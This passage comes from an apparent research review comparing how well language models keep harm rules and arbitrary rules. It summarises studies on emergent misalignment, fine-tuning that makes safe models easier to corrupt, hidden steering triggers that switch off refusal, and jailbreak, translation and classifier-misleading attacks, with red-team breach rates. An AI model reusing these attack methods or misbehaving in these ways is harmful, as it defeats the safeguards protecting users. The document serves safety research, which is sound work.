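The objection is also weakened by what 4chan posts contain, which is many insults and presumably little text that condemns them. The extra pretraining therefore gave the model more examples of toxic content but taught it little about such content being something to avoid. The entanglement argument isn't specific to harm either. On that argument, a concept gets a cleaner direction because it appears often, and colours appear often in ordinary text. If frequency makes a concept easy to suppress, "purple" should be easy to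 suppress too.

### Starting safety data earlier or later

Another experiment added text that does explain what is wrong with harmful material. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included both harmful web pages rewritten to explain their dangers and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, they also inserted a special tag into unsafe text. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never, and the models read only safe text until then.

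Linear probes on the last layer separated safe from unsafe text best in models that saw the safety data from the start of pretraining, especially with the tags. But under ordinary decoding, models that first saw the data after 20% or 60% of pretraining usually gave the fewest harmful answers, both straight after pretraining and after instruction training. Among the base models, those that never saw the safety data were the least safe, so some exposure clearly helped, but a clearer internal distinction between safe and unsafe text didn't reliably come with safer behaviour.

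The result changed when the researchers used their SafeBeam method, which writes ten continuations in parallel and discards the half in which the unsafe tag is most likely to come next. With this method, the earliest start gave the safest models. This makes sense, because a well-learned concept should help more when the method uses it directly. SafeBeam acts on the model's own estimate that a passage is unsafe, whereas ordinary decoding relies on training to connect that estimate with a refusal.

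Under a GCG attack, the starting point made no noticeable difference with ordinary decoding. With SafeBeam, the models that started after 20% or 60% resisted better than those that started at once, even though the latter had the cleanest internal separation. In this comparison, which is about as direct as the literature offers, a cleaner internal concept did not make a model more resistant to attack.

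Sam and colleagues acknowledge that a model that starts earlier also sees more safety data, so the design can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. They point out that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. This rules out that more is always better, but there could still be an ideal amount that the middle starting points happened to be near.

### Easy rules and hard rules

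If prior exposure helps at all, it may help some rules more than others. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this in an invented language, which let them control everything a model learned. Each prompt is a chain of hidden "steps" written out as tokens, and each task asks the model to reply with certain steps. Every task has two coherent answers, which in the easiest task are the last step in the chain and the first.

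The researchers pretrained a small GPT-2 model on both kinds of answer and then trained it to give the first kind everywhere. Next, they trained it for eight steps to give the second kind on one task in one domain, and measured how far this habit spread. They call the second kind "misaligned", but the label is arbitrary, so the experiment is a fair model of any habit that training teaches in one setting.

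They repeated this with four models, raising the share of second-kind answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, the habit appeared in 15% to 18% of answers outside the setting where the model learned it, whatever the share. On the hardest task, which involves listing every step that belongs to a hidden set, this rate rose from about 7% to 15%. As a percentage of the rate in the original setting, it rose from 20% to 37%.

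A ban on "purple" looks more like the easy task. Whether a word appears is about the simplest property an answer can have, so we shouldn't expect more preparation in pretraining to widen the ban's coverage much. A harm rule looks more like the hard task because it depends on membership of a category that nobody can list in full, so prior exposure could matter a great deal. This supports premise 4 for harm rules, but it helps the objection less than it might seem to, because even with the greatest exposure, performance on the hard task only matched performance on the easy one. A pretrained concept of harm might similarly raise a harm rule's coverage to the level a word ban reaches without help, but no higher.

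The evidence is thin, with only one model at each level of exposure and no model without exposure. For this comparison, the researchers also report the raw rate of second-kind answers, not the increase over the model before its last round of training. A model pretrained entirely on such answers may have kept giving some of them all along, which would inflate the rise on the hard task. Askin and colleagues say it is an open question whether the pattern holds in natural language.

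A related result suggests the same thing, though. Across six tasks in a simpler version of the invented language, a new habit spread further across domains when the model had learned the task well beforehand. Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task may rely on computations shared between domains, so a change in one domain reaches the others.

### Is harm one rule or many?

A pretrained concept could also help by tying many prohibitions together. The evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a safe chat model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied why this happens in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that Soligo's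 team found training produces a generally misaligned model much more easily than one that misbehaves only in the narrow domain. Soligo's team compared the two solutions by efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the training examples with a small change to the model, and a stable one survives small disturbances.

Zhang and colleagues tried to train a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice without making it behave worse more broadly. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, but found no run that fitted the bad advice as well as the others and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how safe its answers would be afterwards. This worked with activity from either the pretrained model or the chat model,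 so what pretraining leaves behind seems to affect where a change in behaviour spreads.

The same generality can help enforcement. Askin and colleagues retrained chat models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly harmful, using good answers of a single kind, such as advice about sport. Almost any single kind brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero on a test set covering 29 subjects. Teaching a model good conduct in one area apparently teaches it much of the good conduct needed in others. A ban on "purple" spread to "violet" in the purple experiment, but nobody would expect it to spread to an unrelated word such as "table".

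This is probably the best argument that harm rules have better coverage than arbitrary ones. But pretraining may not be the only cause, because these chat models had already been through extensive safety training. Askin and colleagues suggest that this safety training could explain why, in related experiments, good behaviour was easier to restore than bad behaviour was to transmit.

There is also a drawback. If one general disposition supports all the harm rules, a developer who damages it in one area weakens every rule, so training on a few thousand bad answers about finance can loosen a rule about medicine. There is no obvious reason why the same training would weaken a ban on an arbitrary word such as "purple".

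### When earlier exposure makes a model easier to turn

Li and colleagues found that models with more exposure to toxic text were easier to make polite. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, found that exposure to harmful examples can also make a safe model easier to corrupt. They trained some copies of Qwen1.5 models, in three sizes, on 1,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests, then gave all the copies the same safety training on another 1,000 examples. Afterwards, all the copies looked equally safe, complying with less than 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench on average.

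The researchers then trained every copy on harmful answers and measured how quickly it began to comply with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that led to harmful compliance, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | 200 harmful examples, no earlier exposure | 200 harmful examples, earlier exposure | 800 harmful examples, no earlier exposure | 800 harmful examples, earlier exposure |
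|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5 | 25.4 | 22.9 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | 32.9 | 44.8 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 43.3 | 47.3 | 49.5 | 54.4 |

After 200 examples, the copies with earlier exposure were worse at every size. The difference was clearest at 4 billion parameters, but there it was gone by 800 examples. At 7 billion, the four-point gap after 200 examples was smaller than the standard deviation across training runs, which was seven to eight points.

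Yang and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity before this last round of training. As each model wrote its answer, they translated the activity in its middle and later layers into the 20 words most strongly represented there, and counted those that named a harmful goal or a means to it. For example, "phishing" appeared among the 20 while one model was refusing a request. The copies with earlier exposure had more of these harm-related words on average, but by at most about 0.1 words in 20. If we count this as a stronger concept, the copies with the stronger concept had the weaker prohibition.

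However, the experiment doesn't apply neatly to premise 4. The early training taught the models to comply with harmful requests, whereas pretraining on 4chan posts only exposes a model to toxic text. The later harmful examples also seem to come from the same set of 1,000 prompts as the early ones, so the exposed copies were partly relearning answers they had given before. And the study had no copies that received a similar amount of harmless extra training, so it can't show whether the harmful content mattered or any extra early training would have had the same effect.

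The copies behaved alike before the last round, which suggests that refusal rates can miss differences between models. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, deliberately produced a more extreme case. They fine-tuned three small chat models to keep refusing harmful requests but comply as soon as someone added a fixed vector to their internal activity. They varied only the fine-tuning, so their result shows that such hidden differences are possible but not that pretraining causes them.

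The findings of Li and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues could both be right, because exposure during pretraining might give developers a clearer direction to suppress and also leave more for an attacker to recover. Li and colleagues started from the idea that safety training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text without removing it, which is compatible with both effects. They tested how polite they could make their models, but not how quickly further training on toxic text would undo this. Testing that on their DPO-trained models would show whether a stronger concept makes a prohibition last or only makes it easier to impose.

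## Do models keep harm rules better than arbitrary rules?

If a concept of harm learned in pretraining makes harm rules easier to enforce, finished chat models should keep those rules better than rules a single organisation has made up. Many chatbots have both kinds. The developer trains the model to refuse to help with weapons, and a car maker that deploys the model might add an instruction not to mention other car makers. Several studies have measured how well models follow such added rules in ordinary use, or when users try simple tricks.

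### Rules that only one company has

In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented eight organisations in fields such as car-making, healthcare and finance. Each had a list of things its chatbot may do and a list of things it must not do. The healthcare chatbot may give clinic locations but not diagnoses, and the car maker's chatbot may quote published crash-test results but not mention another manufacturer. The researchers put both lists in the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message.

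They used language models to write and check 5,920 test questions. Some plainly asked for something on one of the lists. The harder ones were permitted questions that looked forbidden and forbidden questions disguised, for example, as hypothetical scenarios. The chatbot had to answer permitted questions substantively and explicitly refuse forbidden ones, keeping to the policies in both cases. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model handled correctly, averaged over the eight organisations.

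| Model | Permitted, plain | Permitted, looks forbidden | Forbidden, plain | Forbidden, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 92.8 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 92.4 | 26.9 | 17.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 97.5 | 91.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 90.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.6 | 79.7 | 37.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.3 | 82.6 | 39.6 | 18.6 |

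The models answered nearly every plain permitted question but refused only 13% to 40% of the plain forbidden ones. (The abstract wrongly attributes that range to adversarial questions.) Choi and colleagues conclude that general safety training doesn't carry over to an organisation's own rules. They didn't test the same chatbots on standard harmful requests, though, so there is no harm score to compare with these results.

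The differences between organisations don't fit the pretrained-concept objection very well. Averaged over the seven models, the car maker's chatbot handled 43% of plain forbidden questions correctly and the healthcare chatbot 20%. Yet the car maker's ban on naming competitors is largely arbitrary, while the danger of amateur diagnosis, which the healthcare chatbot had to avoid, is presumably familiar from pretraining. Each average combines several prohibitions, so this is only weak evidence against the objection.

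A weak model could fairly easily recognise violations of unfamiliar rules in plain questions when that was its only task, so the chatbots' trouble doesn't seem to be that violations are hard to recognise. Choi and colleagues put a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, in front of each chatbot, gave it the same rules, and asked it only to allow or block each question. With this filter, the chatbots handled about 97% of plain forbidden questions correctly and still answered 93% to 95% of plain permitted ones. The filter did much worse on harder questions, scoring 54% to 61% on disguised forbidden ones and below 38% on permitted ones that looked forbidden.

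### When a partial answer is enough

The forbidden column is hard to interpret because the test requires an explicit refusal. Suppose someone asks the car maker's chatbot how its cars compare with a rival's, and it describes its own cars without mentioning the rival. It has kept the rule, but it would probably fail the test because it gave a substantive answer. The order of the models also looks odd for a test of rule-following, with GPT-5 last and Gemma 3 27B first.

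Scoring can't explain all the failures. When Choi and colleagues added an instruction to refuse forbidden questions immediately, scores on the undisguised ones changed by at most about two percentage points and fell in four of the five models. The instruction should have raised scores if the models had only been declining too politely. On disguised questions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 most often failed by stating a refusal and then providing the forbidden content.

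Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored answers differently in *Beyond Single-Policy* and got a very different result. They generated 30 fictional companies with a total of 882 rules. For each test question, they listed in advance what the answer had to include and avoid, and a judge model checked the answer against that list. When only one rule applied, five recent models made errors on 2.4% to 4.2% of questions.

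These questions mix permissions with prohibitions, so the models could do worse on prohibitions than the average suggests, though the weakness could hardly be as large as the one Choi and colleagues found. Even if prohibitions made up only a quarter of the questions and every error fell on one, the models would have broken them 10% to 17% of the time. Newer models may explain some of the difference between the studies, but much of it probably comes from what each study counted as success.

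Errors rose to between 15.9% and 49.3% when a single answer had to satisfy several rules. For example, one rule might allow general information about a product while another forbids personal medical advice, so a good answer to a diabetic customer has to include the product information without the medical advice. Question length probably doesn't explain the errors, since longer questions were no harder than shorter ones. In most failures, the chatbot either included the forbidden part or left out the permitted part, but not both.

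Like the colour rule, many company rules therefore require the model to answer while avoiding what is prohibited. Harm rules can require this too, for example when only part of a chemistry question is safe to answer, so a fair comparison would use harm rules and arbitrary rules that are alike in this respect.

### A harmful request and a forbidden phrase

Some of OpenAI's published tests are closer to the contrast between the weapon rule and the colour rule. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open chat models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and versions of them that OpenAI trained further to classify text. The tests of harmful requests include a standard set, a harder set of long conversations, and a set that adds known jailbreaks. In other tests, an instruction forbids the model to write a certain phrase, such as "access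 granted", or to reveal a made-up password, and the user tries to trick the model into disobeying.

The table shows the chat models' pass rates in per cent. Ranges run from the harm category with the lowest pass rate to the one with the highest. For the phrase and the password, the first number is for a rule in the system message, which has the highest authority, and the second is for a rule in the developer message, which ranks below it.

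| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 96.7–100 | 94.7–100 |
| Harmful requests in long conversations | 69.2–96.7 | 65.6–95.1 |
| Harmful requests with known jailbreaks | 97.9–99.3 | 96.0–98.2 |
| Forbidden phrase | 91.2, 90.9 | 79.3, 66.1 |
| Secret password | 96.5, 100 | 94.7, 94.6 |

The smaller model followed the standard harm rules much better than the ban on a phrase. The jailbreak row is the fairer comparison, because the user is also trying to trick the model in the phrase test, and it shows the same gap. But some harm scores from the long conversations were as low as the phrase scores, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of harm test. The grading may also differ, since language models judged the harm tests.

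The password result doesn't fit neatly into a simple split between harmful and arbitrary content. A made-up password is arbitrary, yet both models protected it about as well as they kept the standard harm rules. One explanation is that the models learned from pretraining to treat even a new password as secret, because human writing is full of passwords that people must not reveal. A simpler explanation is that the user has to extract the password without knowing it, whereas anyone can ask a model to repeat "access granted". OpenAI also trained these models on conflicts between instructions from different sources, and that training may have included secrets.

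Further training to classify text seems to have weakened the phrase ban more than the harm rules. The pass rate on forbidden phrases fell by 10 to 12 percentage points for the larger model and 15 to 22 points for the smaller one, while the largest drop in any harm category was about nine points. (The heading for the smaller classifier's phrase scores names the larger one, evidently by mistake.) OpenAI offers no explanation. The harm rules may have held up better because the models learned the underlying concepts in pretraining, or because harm rules receive much heavier training.

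### Guard models and unfamiliar rules

A *guard model* is a separate model that checks the messages in a conversation and flags those that break a rule. Because it doesn't write the answer, testing it separates recognizing a violation from acting on it. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested guard models on six sets of ordinary harms and on a new set of 543 conversations with custom rules. The custom rules cover topics such as discounts, religion and the length of an answer.

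They report F1 scores, which for a classifier combine precision $P$, the share of flagged messages that really break a rule, with recall $R$, the share of violations that the guard flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A guard that flagged only 12% of violations, but was right in nine out of ten of its flags, would score about 21%.

| Model | Ordinary harms, average F1 (%) | Custom policies, F1 (%) |
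|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| NemoGuard | 72.3 | 23.7 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 54.0 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |

The first five models are guards trained mainly on harm, and most of them nearly fail on custom policies. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B are general chat models prompted to act as guards, and their scores drop by only seven or eight points. Specialised training on a fixed list of harms is a likelier main cause of the gap than pretraining, which should produce about as large a gap in general models. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from Ant Group, similarly argues that guards with fixed categories learn shortcuts that link the surface of a message to a label.

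The custom test is also harder. A typical policy contains ten rules, and some conversations require the guard to count words or combine facts from several turns. This difficulty, rather than the unfamiliarity of the rules, may explain part of the remaining gap in the general models.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy with each request and reason about whether a text violates it. The larger one scored an F1 of 82.9% on a standard moderation set and 46.3% in a test with several policies at once. In the second test, the model gets credit only if it is right about every policy. A model that was right on each of five policies 86% of the time, independently, would score about 47%. OpenAI published no separate score for unfamiliar rules, so it isn't possible to tell from these two figures whether the model handles harm better than unfamiliar rules.

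Hoover and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a comparison with equal training. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-4B, on 40,000 labelled examples, then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 more. They trained one copy only on ordinary harms, another only on custom policies, and a third on an equal mix.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | Ordinary harms (WildGuard), F1 (%) | Custom policies, F1 (%) |
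|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary harms | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Custom policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Equal mix | 77.2 | 66.7 |

With the same amount of training, the copy trained on custom policies did nearly as well on the custom-policy test as the copy trained on harms did on the harm test, even though the custom-policy test is probably harder. This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar rules need far more training data, at least for recognising violations.

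The transfer between the two kinds of rule fits the objection better. Training on custom policies raised the harm score by 27 points, although the custom data contained no safety categories, while training on harms raised the custom score by less than seven. This could be because the model already knew a good deal about harm and mainly had to learn how to apply a rule, or because varied training teaches a general skill and narrow training doesn't. Training another copy on a narrow set of rules unrelated to harm, such as rules about discounts only, would help separate the two explanations.

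### Attaching refusal to harmless topics

The objection would be stronger if refusal could only latch on to harm. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, showed that it can have other triggers. Their method uses a refusal vector $\mathbf{v}$, which makes the model refuse, and a condition vector $\mathbf{c}$, which represents the kind of request that should cause it to. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activity, the method changes it to

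$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + f(s)\,\alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $s$ measures how closely $\mathbf{x}$ lines up with $\mathbf{c}$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The function $f$ is 1 if $s$ falls on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the model behaves normally on all other requests.

To get $\mathbf{v}$, the researchers paired 100 harmless everyday instructions, such as one to explain dark matter, with typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. They first tested the vector with harm as the condition. In Hermes 2 Pro, an eight-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones.

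They then built condition vectors for five kinds of request: hate speech, crime planning, sexual content, legal opinions and health consultations. They could make a model refuse legal or health questions while still answering ordinary ones. They could also reverse the condition so that the model refused everything outside one topic, as a company might want for a specialised health assistant. This worked even for topics they had not used to build the vectors, such as gambling.

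Each of the five topics had 700 example prompts, so the harmful ones had no advantage in data. Confining a model to one topic worked better the more that topic differed in meaning from the others. It worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which Lee and colleagues attribute to hate speech being further from the other topics. Distinctness could explain the difference, although five topics are too few to rule out a separate effect of harm.

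These experiments suggest that refusal doesn't have to be linked to harm in the way premise 2 describes, and that a developer can connect it to any topic the model represents clearly enough. However, software makes this connection by checking a threshold and adding a vector, so the experiments don't show how readily ordinary training would build the same link into the model. All five conditions are also topics, so the method would suit a ban on gardening but not the colour rule.

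### Trained rules and prompted rules

Unequal training is the most serious problem for any comparison between harm rules and local ones. Developers use many examples to train models to follow harm rules, while the organisations in these tests mostly stated their rules in a prompt. Models could follow harm rules more reliably for that reason alone.

OpenAI's attempt to stop its models from talking about goblins illustrates the difference. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces their frequent mentions of goblins to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to answers without it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex,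 its coding tool. The instruction bans mentions of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in Willison, 2026).

That exception means the ban isn't purely lexical, since the model has to judge relevance. OpenAI hasn't published how often the model follows it. The prompt was a stopgap. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data, because developers use training to enforce the rules that matter enough to them.

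Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the rules of seven of their organisations and tested it on the eighth, a telecom company. Its score on disguised forbidden questions rose from 0% to 60–62%, with little loss on permitted ones. The model had not seen the telecom company's rules in training, so it must have learned something general about obeying a list of prohibitions. Much of the weakness they found in prompted chatbots may therefore come from a lack of such training, in which case it would be little evidence about concepts from pretraining.

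No published study appears to have trained a chat model equally hard on a harm rule and an arbitrary rule and then compared how well it follows each. The equal-data test by Hoover and colleagues used guards that classify text, and Lee and colleagues steered their models without training them.

A study of this kind would also have to use the same grader for both rules. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, scored models against rules from developers' specifications, financial regulations and other documents. When two more judge models rescored the same answers, one model's compliance score varied by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. A gap of that size between a harm score and a local-rule score could come entirely from using different judges.

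Rhodes and Singer do not supply the missing comparison, although the specifications that developers publish contain both harm rules and rules about matters such as tone. They left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that the model providers prohibit. They assert that models keep such rules most reliably, but they did not measure this.

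## Does the pretrained concept of harm protect against deliberate attack?

The trained ban on "purple" held for ordinary questions but failed under deliberate attack. The pretrained-concept objection therefore depends on harm rules withstanding attack better. In the experiment with models pretrained on toxic text, a clearer concept of toxicity improved resistance to automated attacks modestly at most. Studies of finished chat models and their safeguards are more informative, although none compares attacks on a harm rule and an arbitrary rule under the same conditions.

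### A ban on one familiar harm

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, came closest to running the purple experiment on a harm category. They tried to stop models from helping users make bombs without weakening the models' other abilities. Like Kim and colleagues, they wanted an easier version of a hard problem, but they deliberately chose a rule that a word filter couldn't enforce. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores can't be used to judge current systems.

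The researchers graded answers themselves. An answer counted as a failure only if it added accurate technical detail the user hadn't supplied and a middle-school pupil could use the result to build a lethal device. They avoided automated judges because a defender could install the same judge as a filter and get a perfect score. Kim and colleagues got roughly that result when they filtered toxic answers with the same service that scored them.

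Whatever the models learned in pretraining, this standard makes the bomb rule easier to keep than the colour rule, which a single word breaks. Wang and colleagues explicitly excluded attacks that only get a model to produce a chosen string, since even a model with random parameters could fail that way. Their attackers also had less access, since they knew the prompts behind each defence and could sometimes see next-token probabilities, but didn't have the parameters. The formal definition of the problem limits an attack to $2,000 of queries.

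The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced usable instructions. The known jailbreaks are 321 prompts from public benchmarks. In the rewriting attack, another language model keeps revising a request until it works. The third attack asks about an unusual type of bomb. The last attack adds a string found by random search, and the researchers couldn't run this attack on the Claude models. Some figures are lower bounds because people could grade only a sample of the answers.

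| Model | Known jailbreaks | Automated rewriting | Unusual bomb | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0.03 | 40 | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 20 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0.42 | 90 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2.06 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 4.36 | 0.38 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, least adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 10 | 97 |
| The same, most adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

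The test with the unusual bomb is the most relevant to the objection. A general notion of harm should extend a ban to devices that safety training seldom mentions, but here it mostly didn't. Every model with only standard safety training gave real help in at least two of ten tries. The wording of the request may partly explain this, because the researchers adjusted it by hand for each model and didn't try the same wording with an ordinary bomb.

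Adversarial training didn't solve the problem either. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 attacks from HarmBench, which cover many kinds of harm. All the retrained versions resisted the known jailbreaks and the rewriting attack, which resemble the attacks in their training data, but they still failed on the unusual bomb. Each model gave only ten answers, so the difference between 10% and 60% is five answers, which is weak evidence that more adversarial training made this weakness worse.

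Wang and colleagues also tested classifiers that check a model's answers. They considered a classifier broken if it would have to reject more than 5% of ordinary requests to catch every successful jailbreak. On the unusual bomb, four of the five existing classifiers were broken, with rejection rates from 6% to 96%. The fifth, GPT-4o with a prompt, needed to reject only 0.24%, which the researchers attribute to the more powerful model underneath. That fits premise 4, since a more capable model presumably has a better grasp of what makes a device dangerous. But the two other classifiers from the same benchmark were fine-tuned, which may have tied them to more typical cases.

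The GPT-4o classifier then failed completely against a different attack, which plants text in the answer to mislead the classifier. It would have had to reject every ordinary request to catch those answers. The researchers conclude that better capabilities bring new vulnerabilities, presumably because a model that is good at following its developer's instructions also follows instructions an attacker plants in the text.

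The unusual-bomb test used GPT-4o as both the chat model and the classifier. The chat model gave the instructions ten times out of ten, and the classifier caught every explicit answer of this kind. The comparison isn't exact, because the classifier could read the finished answer, where the danger is plainer than in the request. Still, GPT-4o evidently had the information it needed to identify the instructions as dangerous, and it wrote them anyway.

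Wang and colleagues also built a classifier that reasons through a checklist before it decides. It withstood the other attacks, but one of the 321 known jailbreaks consistently got past it, so every defence in the study failed against at least one attack. Requiring a defence to withstand every attack is a stricter test than measuring the average success rate, and most of the individual success rates are far below those for "purple", where optimised strings nearly always worked. The difference in access and the requirement for competent instructions could explain much of this gap.

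### Requests in languages that models know less well

An attacker can sometimes get past a harm rule just by translating the request. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, asked whether this happens because models fail to represent the harm or because they represent it and answer anyway. They tested three chat models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. The six low-resource languages, which include Khmer and Yoruba, each make up less than 0.1% of the archive.

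On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues looked for the missing signal by computing a difference-of-means direction from the ten high-resource languages and using it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall.

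A model could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and still not refuse the harmful ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model refuses whenever a prompt's score is above 6. If harmful prompts in English score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, it handles both correctly. If the scores in Khmer are 5 and 1, they still separate the two kinds of prompt equally well, but the model answers both because neither score is above 6.

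Pushing the activity further along the direction restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed a bigger push. The researchers used this to build a correction that needs no retraining, based on the conditional steering of Lee and colleagues. A small classifier uses the activity to label each prompt harmful or harmless, and the software adds the direction if the label is harmful and removes it otherwise. They trained the classifier on examples in the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. In the last two columns of the table, *selectivity* is the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused.

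| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource (%) | Harmful refused, low-resource (%) | Low-resource selectivity before | Low-resource selectivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 15.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 60.1 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 26.6 | 41.5 |

The paper's title claims more than this. A lower harm score in Khmer means the model represents harm more weakly in that language, so the failure is partly one of representation after all. The abstract concludes only that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures.

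The direction may also not represent the models' judgment of harm. Aziz and colleagues picked the layer where removing the direction did most to stop refusals, so they may have found something closer to a refusal direction than to the separate harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues describe. In that case, the low scores would show only that the refusal signal was too weak to trigger refusals, and the models' judgment of harm would remain untested. The harmful and harmless prompts could also differ in topic, and that difference would remain after translation.

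Of the failures that remained in Gemma after the correction, 94% were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had labelled correctly but the model answered despite the push. A simple gap between recognising harm and acting on it therefore describes Qwen's failures better than Gemma's.

The result partly supports the objection and partly weakens it. The models still refused over four times as many harmful as harmless requests in languages with very little web text, which suggests that protection spreads well beyond the languages that dominate training. But a usable signal of harm was often present when the ban failed, so having the concept wasn't enough. Spreading between languages also isn't unique to harm. Training against "purple" also suppressed "violet" in French, though French, unlike those languages, has plenty of web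 text.

### How well harm rules resist attack now

Developers now supplement refusal training on the most dangerous subjects with classifiers that monitor the conversation and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic builds some of these from a "constitution", a policy that describes in ordinary language what is and isn't allowed. A language model uses the policy to generate examples for training the classifier.

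*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four such systems, all covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers looked for attacks that would get a model to answer eight target questions. An attack counted as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

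| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

Attackers seriously breached the last system once in an estimated 1,736 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. When Anthropic ran the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, it flagged only one exchange in 2,000, and some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful. By contrast, the general harm classifier that Kim and colleagues tried rejected most harmless reading-comprehension answers, but Anthropic's covers a narrower subject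 and had its thresholds set on ordinary conversations.

The breach rates look like steady progress, but the counts are too small to show it. If the last system were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaches on average. Treating breaches as independent events, the chance of seeing no more than one would be

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

or about one in eight. And paid testers don't find everything. Outside experts, with a lot of effort and automated tools, found attacks on the third system that worked across the whole set of questions, although the paid testers had found none.

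The probe in the last system is relevant to the objection because it reads the protected model's own activity. In tests on about 7,000 earlier attack attempts, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks. It was almost as good as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and took almost no extra computation. What Claude has learned about dangerous chemistry and biology is evidently useful for enforcement. However, the attempts weren't designed to fool the probe. The probe also needed many labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that pretraining alone supplied the signal. Nobody seems to have published a similar probe for an arbitrary rule.

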